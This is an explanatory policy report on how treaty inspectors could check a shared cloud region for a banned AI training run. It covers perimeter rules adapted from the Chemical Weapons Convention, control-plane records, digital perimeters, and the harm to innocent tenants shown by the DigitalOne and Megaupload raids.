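# Inspecting multi-tenant cloud regions without exposing other customers' data

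## What would an inspector find in a shared cloud region?

A cloud provider rents out computing power from its data centers. Its customers, or tenants, usually share buildings and networks, and many share individual machines. This arrangement, called multi-tenancy, keeps prices down because one stock of equipment serves all of them. It also makes it hard to inspect one tenant alone, since inspectors have to work among equipment that the other tenants are using.

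Suppose a group of states agrees to ban AI training runs (the long computations that produce AI models) above a certain size. One of them, the requesting state, suspects that a company is carrying out a banned run on machines it rents from a commercial cloud in another member's territory. The requesting state demands a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a named place, at short notice, on suspicion of a breach. The inspected state has to let the team in. The suspected company may be one of many tenants there, and the others may include banks, hospitals and ministries.

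No treaty in force in December 2026 gives any state the right to demand an inspection of a shared cloud region. Chemical arms control includes challenge inspections, but for AI they have only been proposed.

### From the region down to the chip

The three best-known Western providers, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, organize their data centers in the same two upper layers, regions and availability zones. A region is a provider's group of data centers in one area. AWS's *Availability Zones* defines an availability zone as one or more data centers with their own power and network, so that a fire or a power cut in one zone leaves the others running. AWS places the zones of a region up to about 100 km apart. Google Cloud builds its regions from three or more zones in three or more data centers, though in Stockholm, Mexico, Osaka and Montreal the three zones are still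 in one or two data centers. A team with permission to inspect "the region" might therefore have to cover several sites that are far apart.

Zone names can also mislead. According to Microsoft's *What are availability zones?*, Azure numbers its zones separately for each subscription (a customer's billing account), so physical zone 1 may appear as zone 2 to one customer and zone 3 to another. A whistleblower's tip that the run is "in zone 2" would not identify any particular building until someone looked up the numbering for that subscription, which is easy for anyone with access to it.

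Below the zone is the data center building, which contains one or more halls, large rooms with common power and cooling. The halls hold rows of racks, the racks hold servers, and a server for AI work holds several accelerators, the specialized chips that do most of the arithmetic in training. Most accelerators are graphics processors (GPUs), but Google also has its own design, the TPU. Fast cables join the servers so that thousands of chips can work on one model.

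The provider might not own the building. Google Cloud leases some of its data centers from third parties, and inspectors at such a site would need the landlord's cooperation as well as the provider's.

### The software that decides who is where

On an ordinary cloud server, a program called a hypervisor divides one physical computer into several virtual machines, each of which looks to its user like a complete computer. The hypervisor starts, stops and manages these virtual machines, but according to AWS's *Traditional virtualization primer*, the great majority of their operations run directly on the processor without involving the hypervisor. An inspector could therefore learn from the hypervisor how many virtual machines are on a server and how large they are, but not most of what they compute.

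Networks also have a software layer. Each tenant can have a virtual network, which AWS's *Infrastructure security in Amazon EC2* describes as a logically isolated area of the cloud (EC2 is AWS's service for renting virtual machines). Two servers on the same switch can belong to different virtual networks and be unable to exchange data, while servers in different halls can share a virtual network. An inspector who traced the cables would learn which machines could work together, but not which ones do.

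The control plane sits above both layers and is the provider's software that assigns machines to tenants. When a tenant orders a virtual machine from AWS, the control plane finds a physical server with free capacity, allocates a network interface, prepares a storage volume, issues credentials, adds security rules and then stores the results, according to AWS's *Control planes and data planes*. Azure's equivalent is the fabric controller. According to Microsoft, each fabric controller manages one cluster of about 1,000 machines, keeps an inventory of the hardware, and restarts a tenant's virtual machine on a healthy server when its server fails.

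These records are the best available guide to which tenant is using which server. Without them, an inspector would learn little from walking through the hall, because the servers and racks look identical and the same accelerator can train a forbidden model in the morning and sort another customer's photographs in the evening. Microsoft calls its method of placing virtual machines "nearly impossible to predict at the physical host level". It presents this as a protection against attackers, who would first have to get a virtual machine of their own onto the victim's server. This unpredictability also makes it harder for an inspector on the floor to work out which servers a tenant is using.

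Tenants' virtual machines can also move between servers. During maintenance, Google Cloud moves most running virtual machines to other servers in the same zone without any action by the tenant, while some machine types shut down and restart elsewhere. An inspection team that arrived a week after the suspicious activity might therefore find a different tenant on the server.

The staff on site may not be able to help an inspector. At Microsoft, data center engineers patrol the premises, escort visitors and repair hardware, but they have no access to customer data. The engineers who deploy software and diagnose faults can get access, mostly for a limited time when a task requires it. They can do much of their work remotely, so the people an inspector would most like to question could be in another city.

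An inspector can still count accelerators, read their model numbers and look at the power and cooling equipment. This puts an upper limit on the size of any run the hall could support. But a count of 20,000 chips is equally consistent with one tenant using all of them and with forty tenants using 500 each.

### Four degrees of sharing

How much an inspection would affect other tenants depends on how the suspect rents capacity. Most cases fit one of four arrangements, although contract details differ.

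| Arrangement | What the tenant has to itself | What it still shares with others |
|---|---|---|
| Split server | Some processor cores and part of the memory | The server, storage, network, power, cooling, the provider's staff |
| Whole server | The server | Storage, network, power, cooling, the provider's staff |
| Dedicated cluster in a shared hall | A block of servers, usually with the fast network between them | Network links out of the hall, often storage, power, cooling, the provider's staff |
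| Rented space | Its own machines, with their storage and internal network | The building, outside network lines, power, cooling, the landlord's guards and technicians |

EC2 splits servers between tenants by default, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Dedicated Instances*. The partitions are fairly strict. In an example from AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, a virtual machine with 16 virtual processors receives eight physical cores and 32 GiB of memory, and no other tenant's work runs on those cores while the machine exists. Some cheaper types of virtual machine share a core in turns, and the hypervisor clears one tenant's traces before the next tenant starts. These measures protect tenants from each other's software, but not from someone unplugging the server, which would stop every tenant on it.

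A tenant can pay for sole use of a physical server. AWS sells this with a hypervisor or, as AWS's *Host and Instance Features* describes, as "bare metal" without one. Only the server is reserved for the tenant, however. AWS notes that the storage volume attached to a Dedicated Instance does not run on single-tenant hardware, and Microsoft puts its dedicated hosts in the same data centers as all its other servers, on the same network and underlying storage. A Dedicated Instance that stops and starts again may also come back on a different server.

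With a dedicated cluster, the provider sets aside a block of racks for one customer. This is much easier to inspect, because that customer's machines are together and the provider can identify them. Another customer's racks may begin a few steps away, on the same power and cooling.

In colocation, unlike in a cloud region, the tenant rents space and brings its own machines. The landlord supplies a cage or a room, electricity, cooling and security. The landlord will know who rents the space and how much power it draws, but probably not much else. The tenant runs its machines without a provider's control plane, so the tenant, who is the suspect, holds any record of the work done on them.

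*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines large-scale use as thousands of AI chips running for several months. A job of that size fills many whole servers, and its chips have to exchange data constantly, which favors putting them close together. In 2026, an inspector can therefore expect to find large AI jobs on dedicated clusters, or at least on large numbers of whole servers, and in space or entire buildings that the AI company rents or owns. It is hard to establish how many large training runs use each arrangement, because the contracts are rarely public.

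Google Cloud's *AI Zones* describes zones that have a large stock of accelerators and are located away from a region's standard zones. The AI zone of the Dallas region is in Austin, and that of the Council Bluffs region in Iowa is in Lincoln, Nebraska. A later Google Cloud list includes one in Europe. Google recommends these zones for training large language models, adapting smaller models and running finished ones, and it restricts the creation of virtual machines without accelerators there. An inspector would therefore probably find other AI customers in such a zone, and would be unlikely to find a hospital's appointment system.

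A training job in such a zone also stores some of its data elsewhere. Google Cloud advises customers to keep their training data and checkpoints (saved copies of the model as training proceeds) in the region's standard zones, with only a fast working store beside the chips. Inspectors with access only to the Austin building could therefore find the accelerators but miss the saved model. This separation will make it awkward to draw a perimeter, the agreed line around the inspected place.

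### What the proposals would have inspectors do

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) surveys ten ways of checking compliance, including data center inspections. The inspectors it describes would compare chip identification numbers with a declared inventory, check that the site's total computing power stays under an agreed limit, and look for unapproved chip models, signs of tampering and missing security measures. They would also examine records of large training runs and activity logs recorded by the chips themselves. Inspectors could visit periodically or stay on site permanently. Challenge inspections, modeled on those of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), are another option.

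The items on this list differ in how well they would work in a shared cloud. Hardware checks concern the building, so a team could carry them out without opening any tenant's data. They would reveal a site that is larger than its owner declared, but not a forbidden run on properly declared chips, which is the suspicion in this case. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that inspections would probably need chips that keep activity logs to detect unauthorized training. Such logs would cover every tenant who had used the chip, and a cheater could falsify them. Wasil and colleagues' precedent, the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, has the same limit. It provided for 18 inspections a year on each side, mostly to count and confirm weapons. Inspectors can count chips in much the same way, but not computations, which leave no physical object behind.

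To protect secrets, Wasil and colleagues suggest giving inspectors enough access to establish that no unauthorized training run is under way, but not enough to see exactly what the machines are doing. Chemical inspectors use a procedure with a similar aim, called managed access, in which the inspected side may shield secrets unrelated to the suspicion but must still help to resolve it.

Baker and colleagues, a group led from the research organization RAND, start from what the verifying side has to establish. It must confirm that the declared uses of large-scale computing are what their owners claim and that they obey the rules. It must also confirm that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centers or in hidden ones. They then propose six "layers" of verification, each of which could, if fully built, do the job alone:

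- security features inside the AI chips, which could log traces of what the chips do
- network taps, devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical quantities such as power use, for comparison with the declared work
- programs to protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with personnel
- the work of national intelligence agencies

The layers that rely on people could start with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect the technical layers to be open to circumvention until research and infrastructure have progressed substantially.

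Checking for undeclared use in known data centers is much more delicate in a shared region, because a full account of who used the chips has to include innocent tenants. The restriction to thousands of chips over months should exclude most tenants on size alone, provided that someone trustworthy can establish the sizes. The human layers are also somewhat weaker in a cloud, because the provider's engineers may not know what a tenant is training, and the tenant's own employees, who do know, may work in another country, beyond the reach of the inspected state.

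The most optimistic of the three proposals also requires the most construction. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that rules about computations in data centers cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. In their scheme, equipment in the inspected party's data center produces cryptographic commitments, short codes that each bind the party to a specific piece of data without revealing it. The party later submits the data itself to a neutral data center that both sides built and secured together. Computers there check whether the data match the codes and comply with the rules, and release only the result.

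The commitments could come from confidential computing, a protection already in some leading AI chips that hides a workload's data even from the provider. Google Cloud lists NVIDIA's version as an option in some of its zones. The commitments could instead come from new network hardware that makes commitments about all the traffic in the data center. Harack and colleagues think these add-on devices might be designed, built and deployed in as little as several months of focused effort, but they say the cost and difficulty of doing this at scale are unknown.

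They make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train large models across several distant data centers with little loss of efficiency. This would trouble cloud inspectors in particular, and it contradicts the expectation that a big job will sit in one block. If the assumption holds, a company could rent a modest number of chips in each of several regions, from different providers, and no single hall would look unusual.

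The Oxford scheme also depends on equipment installed before the suspicion arises, because nobody can make a trustworthy commitment to a computation after it has finished. A team that entered an ordinary cloud region in December 2026 would have to rely mainly on the provider's records and whatever the provider and its staff were willing to explain.

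## Where can the perimeter run when the suspect has no building of its own?

Before inspectors can enter a place, both sides have to know where it begins and ends. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that has banned chemical weapons since 1997, offers a detailed model for settling this at short notice. Part X of its Verification Annex, reproduced in full in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, covers challenge inspections, and much of it concerns the perimeter. These rules give a good idea of how a boundary designed for chemical plants would work in a shared cloud, though an AI treaty would not have to copy them.

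Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, reports that no state requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first five years. The book instead records a workshop at which 28 experts worked through a fictional inspection, with lessons from trials Britain had held at its own government sites.

### How the chemical treaty draws the line

The requesting state must specify the country, the size and type of the site, and the nature of its concern when it files the request, but it can withhold the location until later. The inspected state must learn the location at least 12 hours before the inspection team reaches the point of entry, such as an airport. The requesting state supplies a site diagram tied to map coordinates, if possible to the nearest second, which is about 30 meters. If it can, it also draws the perimeter it wants.

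Under paragraph 8, the requested perimeter must run at least 10 meters outside any buildings or other structures. It may not cut through an existing security enclosure, such as a fenced compound, and it must run at least 10 meters outside any enclosure that the requesting state wants to include. If the requested perimeter doesn't meet these rules, the inspection team redraws it.

The official US commentary, the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, explains the 10-meter margin. The inspected state must give access within the requested perimeter, so a requesting state that could draw the line along a building's outer wall might force its way inside. With the margin, the inspected state can meet its duty by admitting inspectors to the ground around the building, and can negotiate over access to the building itself.

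The commentary allows a perimeter that runs entirely inside an outer fence, so on a campus with several data centers behind one fence, the requesting state could draw the line around just one building if the buildings were far enough apart. If a neighboring building stood 8 meters away, a line at 10 meters would run through it, so the perimeter would presumably have to include that building too.

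Under these rules, nobody can request anything smaller than a building, such as a hall, a locked cage or a single rack, because the perimeter has to clear the building's walls by 10 meters. In a shared cloud, the perimeter therefore includes every tenant in the building, and access can be narrowed only within it. Part X allows this by having the team write a plan that lists the areas it wants to see, after which the two sides negotiate access to each. The inspected side may shield some things and offer a sample of others.

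A tenant inside the perimeter will not necessarily be inspected. A bank's racks, for example, could stay locked for the whole visit. But the inspection team could ask to see them, which it could not do if they were outside the perimeter, and it could check commercial vans taking away the bank's old equipment.

The inspected state can propose an alternative perimeter, but only a larger one that contains the whole requested perimeter. The alternative should also stay close to the requested line, which the state should show in at least two of three ways: by keeping the area similar, by keeping the distance between the lines short and uniform, or by making part of the requested line visible from the alternative. According to the commentary on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the word "should" leaves the inspected state free, in the end, to draw the alternative anywhere around the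 requested area. If the team objects and 72 hours of talks at the site fail, the alternative prevails.

Tucker gives two motives for widening the perimeter. The inspected state may want to keep inspectors away from sensitive buildings while they wait outside, or it may want to "dilute" the search by adding places where it could hide things. On a cloud campus, widening the perimeter from one building to six would bring in the tenants of the other five. The provider and its customers would usually prefer the smallest perimeter, but under Part X the inspected state and the inspection team negotiate it. The requesting state keeps one protection, since the inspected state still owes access within the original, smaller perimeter.

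The table gives the latest times that Part X allows at a site that no state has declared under the treaty.

| Hours after the team reaches the point of entry | What must have happened by then |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before arrival | The inspected state learns the location |
| 12 | The inspected state starts recording vehicles that leave |
| 24 | The inspected state accepts the requested perimeter or proposes its own |
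| 36 | The team reaches the perimeter and takes over the watch on the exits |
| 108 | Talks about the perimeter end, and the team gets access within the requested line |
| 192 | The inspection ends after at most 84 hours, unless the inspected state agrees to more |

With the minimum notice, the inspected state can know the location for five full days before the team gets access. The fictional government in Tucker uses all of this time. The inspectors arrive near the site after 33 hours and get in after exactly 108. The US Department of Defense considered the 108 hours an absolute right of the inspected state, though Tucker notes that this was controversial.

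Most declared sites follow a faster schedule. If the requested perimeter fits within the boundary the state declared in advance, that boundary normally becomes the final perimeter. The team must reach it within 24 hours, and at most such sites a briefing of up to three hours precedes access, so inspectors get in within 27 hours instead of 108. The declared boundary can also be fairly tight, because it covers only the declared plant and not the larger plant site around it. An AI treaty could go further and let a provider declare a single hall in advance, which would give inspectors a perimeter that the ordinary rules of Part X cannot produce.

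*Article X*, part of a draft treaty on dangerous AI from If Anyone Builds It, would require a state to grant access within 24 hours of the call for an inspection, once a majority of an executive council had approved it. But the article refers only to a "suspected site" and has no rule for drawing the site's boundaries. In a shared cloud, the requesting state could take the term to mean the whole campus, while the inspected state could take it to mean two rows of racks.

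### One building, four boundaries

In an invented example, a data center building stands alone behind a fence and contains 1,000 racks in five halls of 200 each, called A to E. The suspect is one of forty tenants and has 50 racks, 32 in hall B and 18 in hall D. If each rack held 72 accelerators, like the rack-sized NVIDIA machine that Harack and colleagues mention, the suspect would have 3,600 chips, enough to count as large-scale use if it runs them for several months.

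Suppose also that the provider wires its racks in groups of 20, each with its own fast network. In hall B, the suspect fills one group and has 12 racks in another. In hall D, it has 18 racks in a third group. The remaining 10 racks in these three groups belong to other tenants.

An AI treaty that dropped the 10-meter rule could use any one of at least four boundaries. The tenant counts below are invented and would change with a different layout.

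| Boundary | Racks inside | Other tenants inside | What it could miss | Whose word it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site fence | 1,000 | 39 | Machines, storage and backups at other sites | Nobody's, since inspectors can see the fence |
| Halls B and D | 400 | 16 | The suspect's machines in halls A, C and E | The provider's, for the choice of halls |
| Three network groups | 60 | 4 | Machines elsewhere that join the run over slower links | The provider's, for the choice of groups, though inspectors can trace the cables |
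| Assigned machines | 50 | 0 | Machines that the suspect rents under another name or has given back | The provider's |

Moving the perimeter from the fence to the two halls spares 23 tenants, and the inspectors have to trust the provider only about which halls hold the suspect's racks. A false answer would be risky for the provider, because any technician who had worked on the suspect's racks in hall A could contradict it. A hall has walls and doors, so guards can control who goes in, but the walls do not stop machines in hall B from exchanging data with machines in hall C.

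The network groups are a better match for a suspected training run, because a large run needs chips that can exchange data quickly. Harack and colleagues propose a similar but smaller unit, the pod, which is a set of dozens to hundreds of chips that work together on related tasks. They suggest that a pod could have its own enclosure, perhaps with at least a few feet between it and other hardware. This gap would give inspectors a visible boundary inside a hall.

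Four other tenants would still be inside the groups in the example. The provider could move their work to other racks before the inspectors arrived, leaving only the suspect's. But the inspectors would have to trust that none of the moved work belonged to the suspect. Network groups would also be a weaker boundary if, as Harack and colleagues assume, developers could spread a large run across distant sites.

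### Why the smallest boundary depends on the control plane

No wall or label marks out the suspect's 50 racks. To find them, the provider has to look up which accounts belong to the suspect, what those accounts rent, which physical servers the rented machines run on, and where those servers stand. Inspectors can check a server's position by reading its serial number. For everything else, they depend on the control plane's records and the engineer who searches them.

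Even an honest search could miss some of the suspect's chips. If the suspect rented another 30 racks through a front company, the control plane would correctly list them under a different customer, and the provider might not know of the connection. A boundary around the suspect's assigned machines would then leave out more than a third of its chips.

The boundary also depends on the period it covers. Suppose the suspect gave back 15 racks last week and three other tenants have since moved into them. A list of the suspect's machines today has 35 racks and no other tenants. A list covering the past three months has all 50 racks but includes the three new tenants. A treaty that used the smallest boundary would therefore also have to define the period. For a run that may have lasted months, the longer list is more useful, so the table's count of zero other tenants is a best case.

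The provider may also have an interest in the answer. Baker and colleagues say it can be hard to tell whether a cloud provider or its customer is to blame for a violation. They suggest requiring providers to report violations, since a provider can reasonably be expected to notice one on its own machines sooner than an international inspector would. Failure to report could then indicate complicity. This duty would encourage providers to look for violations, but it would also give a provider that had missed a large run a reason to make it appear small.

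One remedy is to make providers keep the records before anyone suspects a breach. Under a proposal in War on the Rocks, national law would require cloud providers to produce tamper-evident records. A jointly governed secretariat would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and other monitoring, and would request managed access when the evidence suggested a breach. A provider could not then rewrite its list undetected during the five days before access, although an entry could still have been false when it was first made.

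The larger boundaries can help check the smaller ones, even if inspectors never enter most of the space. In the example, inspectors can count 1,000 racks in the building, and the provider has to account for all of them. If it hides 30 of the suspect's racks, it must attribute them to another tenant or describe them as spare, and the inspectors can test either claim. Baker and colleagues propose similar accounting for computing time. They suggest that electricity meters on the power supply to each server could independently count chip-hours (one chip in use for one hour), the industry's standard billing unit.

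Inspectors have good reason to use two boundaries at once. The building would be the legal perimeter, because they can establish its edge without relying on anyone's claims, and they would start with the machines assigned to the suspect. The other tenants would lose a little privacy, since a full account of the racks shows at least how many each tenant holds.

### When part of the run is in another building

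So far, the example has assumed that everything of interest is in one building. But the suspect might keep its training data and saved models in a storage building 3 km away. In Google Cloud's AI zones, the accelerators can even be in one city and the long-term storage in another.

Part X is poorly suited to this arrangement. According to Tucker, the requesting state has to draw the perimeter as a single continuous line even when a site has several separate areas. A line around both buildings in the example would also enclose 3 km of roads, houses and other businesses. The requesting state would be more likely to ask for two inspections, and it would have to time them together so that the first didn't warn the suspect about the second. Under a quota like the one in the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, which allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in one country, a single suspicion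 about a cloud region could use up several inspections if each site counted separately.

What the inspectors lose depends on what is in the other building:

- Without the storage, they may find busy accelerators but no saved model and no training data, so they have little to compare with the company's account of its work.
- Without the backups, they cannot recover what the suspect has deleted from the main building, and the suspect can use the copies to resume the run after they leave.
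- Without the provider's spare capacity, they may watch 50 racks fall idle while the control plane assigns the suspect new ones.

Spare racks should be the easiest to include in the perimeter, because no tenant is using them. The provider could also agree not to assign any to the suspect during the inspection, which would not affect other customers' orders. A storage building is harder to include, since it may serve many more tenants than the accelerators do. If the backup is in another country, the inspected state has no authority to open the building.

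Even a single building can have several owners. Tucker, describing US practice in 2002, explains that if a site's owner refused access, the government needed a criminal warrant specifying the place and purpose. If a site had two or three owners and all of them refused, the government needed a warrant for each. A leased data center may involve both a landlord and a provider. Where the tenants own their machines, as in colocation, a court might have to decide whether each tenant also counts as an owner.

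### What leaves by road and what leaves by fiber

Paragraphs 23 to 31 of Part X are meant to stop evidence from leaving the site. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival at the point of entry, the inspected state must start recording every land, air and water vehicle that leaves the requested perimeter. It can use traffic logs, photographs, video or chemical detection equipment that the team provides.

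When the inspectors reach the perimeter, they take over. They identify the exits, keep their own logs, take photographs and video, and may go to any other part of the line under escort to look for more exits. All of this happens in a band up to 50 meters wide outside the perimeter. The inspectors may also inspect departing vehicles, but the inspected state can restrict what they see if it makes every reasonable effort to show that the vehicle is unrelated to the suspicion. The checks may not unreasonably hamper or delay the site's normal operation.

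People leaving the site, their private cars, and everything that enters are exempt from inspection. The commentary on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site connects these limits to the US Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches. US negotiators also insisted on the phrase "vehicular traffic" instead of "vehicles" so that inspectors would have no right to check every vehicle.

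These gaps matter even at a chemical plant. With the minimum notice, the inspected state may have known the location for 24 hours before it has to record the first vehicle. Tucker reports that the OPCW, which carries out the inspections, considered such self-monitoring "utterly lacking in credibility". In one trial at a commercial plant, dozens of vehicles left during a change of shift, and the inspectors concentrated on tankers and on large trucks carrying drums. That was sensible because anyone removing a large quantity of chemicals would need a large vehicle. But a drive holding many terabytes of data can fit in a coat pocket, which Part X gives inspectors no right to search.

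The suspect may not need the drive. Over a fiber-optic link that carries 100 gigabits per second, it could send a 10-terabyte saved model to another country in about 13 minutes, and inspectors at the gates would see nothing. It could also stop the run and restart it elsewhere well within the five days before access, so no physical perimeter can keep the workload from leaving. Part X allows the two sides to agree on additional measures at the exits, including sensors. These could presumably include a device on the network lines, but the inspectors have no right to insist on one.

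Under the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, officials could inspect people as well as vehicles leaving the site during the 24 hours before access. This would cover a drive carried out in a coat pocket, but the article does not mention network traffic.

Harack and colleagues call the missing counterpart a digital perimeter, a boundary that data cannot cross without being noticed. They discuss several ways to build one, but all face the same difficulty in the invented building: 39 other tenants need the network too. The simplest is an air gap, which removes every connection to the outside and would cut off everyone. Another option is to encrypt everything that leaves with keys from both the inspected side and the inspectors, so that neither can read it alone, but a bank's customers could not use a website that worked this way. Network equipment that keeps a verifiable record of all traffic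 would leave the tenants connected. But a building with 40 tenants has heavy traffic at all hours, and a device on the main line might not be able to identify the suspect's share.

A digital perimeter would therefore work better around the three network groups than around the building. Harack and colleagues suggest nesting such perimeters, so that data passing out of a pod and then out of the data center would leave a trace at both. They warn that a digital perimeter cannot give full certainty, because a determined cheater could hide data in innocent-looking traffic, for example in the last digits of timestamps. They also assume inspectors have already checked the hardware inside the perimeter for other ways to communicate, which would be hard to do in an 84-hour visit.

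Monitoring that begins after the request therefore comes too late for most of what matters in a data center. AMC Insights (2026) compares arms control with a possible AI treaty and proposes continuous monitoring of computing as the primary layer, with on-site inspections as the backstop. A physical boundary would still be useful under such a system. The working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes monitoring equipment that could, in principle, use off-the-shelf parts and work with existing AI hardware. Confidential data would never leave the facility. The equipment depends on guards, access controls and inspections to ensure correct wiring, since a single unmonitored cable could carry data around it.

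## What harm could an inspection do to other customers and to the provider?

In the hypothetical building, the legal perimeter would include the provider and 39 tenants under no suspicion. An inspection could harm at least five of their interests, and a measure that protects one interest may not protect another. For example, encryption can keep a bank's records secret but can't keep its website running.

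| What is at stake | Does encryption protect it? | Would an inspector need to touch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Content of other tenants' data | Largely, if the keys are kept elsewhere | No |
| Other tenants' identity and usage patterns | No | Partly, to account for all the chips |
| Uninterrupted service | No | No, but a careless inspector could interrupt it |
| The provider's designs and security arrangements | Very little | Partly, such as cabling and assignment records |
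| Legal duties to tenants | Indirectly, by limiting what the provider can hand over | Only where the inspection needs information the provider has promised to protect |

*Compute Monitoring* (Lu 2025, Harvard Journal of Law & Technology) reports that the three large Western providers all encrypt stored data. Customers of AWS and Microsoft can keep the keys to themselves, so that the provider cannot read the data even if a government orders it to. Ordinary encryption doesn't protect data while a program is running, because the processor has to work on decrypted data. Confidential computing closes most of that gap. A tenant that uses both faces little risk if someone copies its disk. An inspector looking for a large training run also has no reason to open unrelated files, such as a hospital's.

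Customers' identities and usage patterns are much more exposed. The control plane's records could reveal that a drug company has tripled its computing this spring, or that a defense ministry has 40 racks in hall C. Inspectors need to know how many racks each tenant holds, but they may not need the tenants' names.

Inspectors could interrupt service by unplugging a shared server or by fitting a device to a network line that many tenants use. They could also learn the provider's network layout, custom server designs, camera positions and guards' habits just by walking around. If the provider builds its regions to a common pattern, inspecting one would reveal something about all of them. Providers have raised security concerns about bank audits as well.

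The legal duties come partly from contracts. According to Lu, Amazon discloses customers' content only when the law or a binding government order requires it, and Microsoft responds only to valid legal process, such as a subpoena or a court order. A letter from a foreign inspector would not meet either standard, so the inspected state would need a national law that turned its treaty obligation into a binding order to the provider. Privacy laws may add further conditions, and a government customer may insist that only people it has vetted come near its machines.

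Two American police operations give some idea of how these interests fare when investigators enter a shared data center.

### DigitalOne, 2011

On June 21, 2011, FBI agents raided a data center in Reston, Virginia, where DigitalOne, a small Swiss web-hosting company, leased space. DigitalOne's chief executive, Sergej Ostroumow, wrote in an email that the agents took "3 enclosures with equipment plugged into them" (Kopytoff, 2011, *F.B.I. Seizes Web Servers, Knocking Sites Offline*, New York Times). An enclosure is a metal frame that holds several thin servers and supplies them with power and network connections. Ostroumow said the FBI was interested in only one client but had taken servers used by "tens of clients".

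He suggested that the agents might have mistaken an enclosure for a single server. He also said that DigitalOne had provided everything needed to find the servers behind a particular internet address. It is unclear when the company did this, because he said it first thought it had a technical fault. DigitalOne had no employees on site. The data center's operator told the company about the raid three hours after it began, and passed on an agent's name and telephone number.

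Ostroumow told the Los Angeles Times (*FBI raid of DigitalOne Web hosting firm knocks out sites*) that the websites of at least 120 companies had gone offline and were still down 35 hours later. He said most of DigitalOne's customers were hosts with hundreds or thousands of smaller customers. Finkle reported for Reuters, in *Web hosting firm says FBI took servers in raid*, that publishers and payment providers were among those affected. These figures come from DigitalOne, which had an obvious interest in blaming the FBI, and the FBI declined to comment. But several customers, including Curbed, a network of news sites, independently confirmed that they had lost service.

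The amount of equipment taken is in dispute. Daring Fireball's *The FBI Confiscated an Instapaper Server in an Unrelated Raid* (2011) includes an update from Marco Arment, founder of the article-saving service Instapaper. Arment wrote that DigitalOne's chief executive had now told him the agents took only one enclosure, with 16 servers, and apparently left the hard drives behind.

Techdirt's *So The FBI Can Just Take A Copy Of All Instapaper User Data With No Recourse?* (2011) quotes Arment's inventory of his server, which includes unencrypted email addresses and the saved content of users' bookmarks. The server also held encrypted passwords for accounts that users had linked from another service, but anyone who had the drive could have decrypted them because the keys were in the website's source code on the same machine.

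That other service, the bookmarking site Pinboard, got its main database server back after about a day. According to Pinboard's *FAQ About The Recent FBI Raid* (2011), the site was offline for several hours and ran with reduced features for about four days. It was disrupted less than some others because a second server held a full copy of its data.

There is little official information to compare with these accounts. An unnamed official told the New York Times that the FBI was investigating a hacker group called Lulz Security. The programmer and activist Aaron Swartz instead linked the raid to an operation against sellers of fake antivirus software. The authorities seized 22 computers and servers in the United States in that operation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Disrupts International Cybercrime Rings Distributing Scareware*. Swartz asked the FBI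 for its records of the raid in correspondence published as *Instapaper raid* (Swartz, 2011). According to his follow-up letter, the FBI had reported finding none under DigitalOne's name.

If Ostroumow was right about the enclosures, most of the harm came from the agents taking a whole frame that held other customers' servers as well as the suspect's. An inspector could make the same mistake with a shared server, storage system or network switch. Someone who knows the equipment and has the provider's authority should therefore be in the hall before anyone touches anything, which was not the case in Reston.

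### Megaupload, 2012

Megaupload was a file-storage service with a reported 150 million registered users. On January 19, 2012, US authorities unsealed charges against it and its founder, Kim Dotcom, that included copyright infringement and money laundering. They froze its funds and searched the premises of its hosting company, Carpathia Hosting, under warrant. Carpathia's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Emergency Motion for Protective Order* (2012) says that Megaupload leased 1,103 servers from the company in the United States and Canada, nearly 570 of them in Ashburn, Virginia. The indictment put the data at about 25 petabytes (25 million gigabytes), while Carpathia counted 28 petabytes.

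Carpathia wrote that the government had "seized" the Ashburn servers but left them in place. The U.S. government's *Response of the United States to Non-Party Kyle Goodwin's Motion* (2012) denies that the government seized any servers. It says that investigators took servers offline, copied selected data and left after about a week. Copying all 1,103 servers would have taken about 22,000 person-hours, according to an estimate that the government attributes to Megaupload. Doing so within the 84 hours that Part X allows for a chemical inspection would require about 260 people working around the clock.

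On January 27, prosecutors announced that they had finished and that the hosting companies could begin deleting the data on February 2. Several parties objected to losing it:

- Megaupload wanted the data for its defense and for its customers.
- The Motion Picture Association of America wanted it preserved for possible lawsuits.
- The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wanted lawful users to get their files back.

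The government said it did not need the data, but it opposed handing the servers to Megaupload, the only party willing to take them. Carpathia could not read the data and could only keep it or delete it. It kept the servers at about $9,000 a day, or nearly half a million dollars by the time it asked the court for help on March 20. It was then moving them to a cheaper site, at a cost of $65,000 for transport and more than $37,000 a month for space. The hardware had a book value of $1.25 million and was bringing in no revenue.

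One of the users was Kyle Goodwin, who filmed high school sports in Ohio. According to *Brief of Interested Party Kyle Goodwin in Support of Emergency Motion* (Goodwin, 2012), he kept his footage on a hard drive and on Megaupload, where he had paid 79.99 euros for two years. The hard drive failed in the same month as the raid. At least four parents had agreed to pay him for highlight reels to send to college recruiters, and he could no longer make them.

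On May 25, 2012, Goodwin asked the court to return his files. He relied mainly on Rule 41(g), a federal rule that lets anyone deprived of property by a search or seizure ask for it back. The government replied that it had never copied his videos and had nothing of his to return. It did not oppose his access to the servers, but said he should hire an expert and pay Carpathia's costs himself. It said he could sue Megaupload or Carpathia for any loss. It argued that a ruling for Goodwin would let anyone sue if a search harmed their business dealings with its target.

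The government also accused Goodwin of inconsistency, because his lawyers had quoted a court's warning about broad searches that collect innocent people's data, yet complained that investigators had failed to secure his. The government described his difficulty fairly but did not resolve it. Copying less data protected the privacy of his files, but it also let the investigators avoid any duty to return them.

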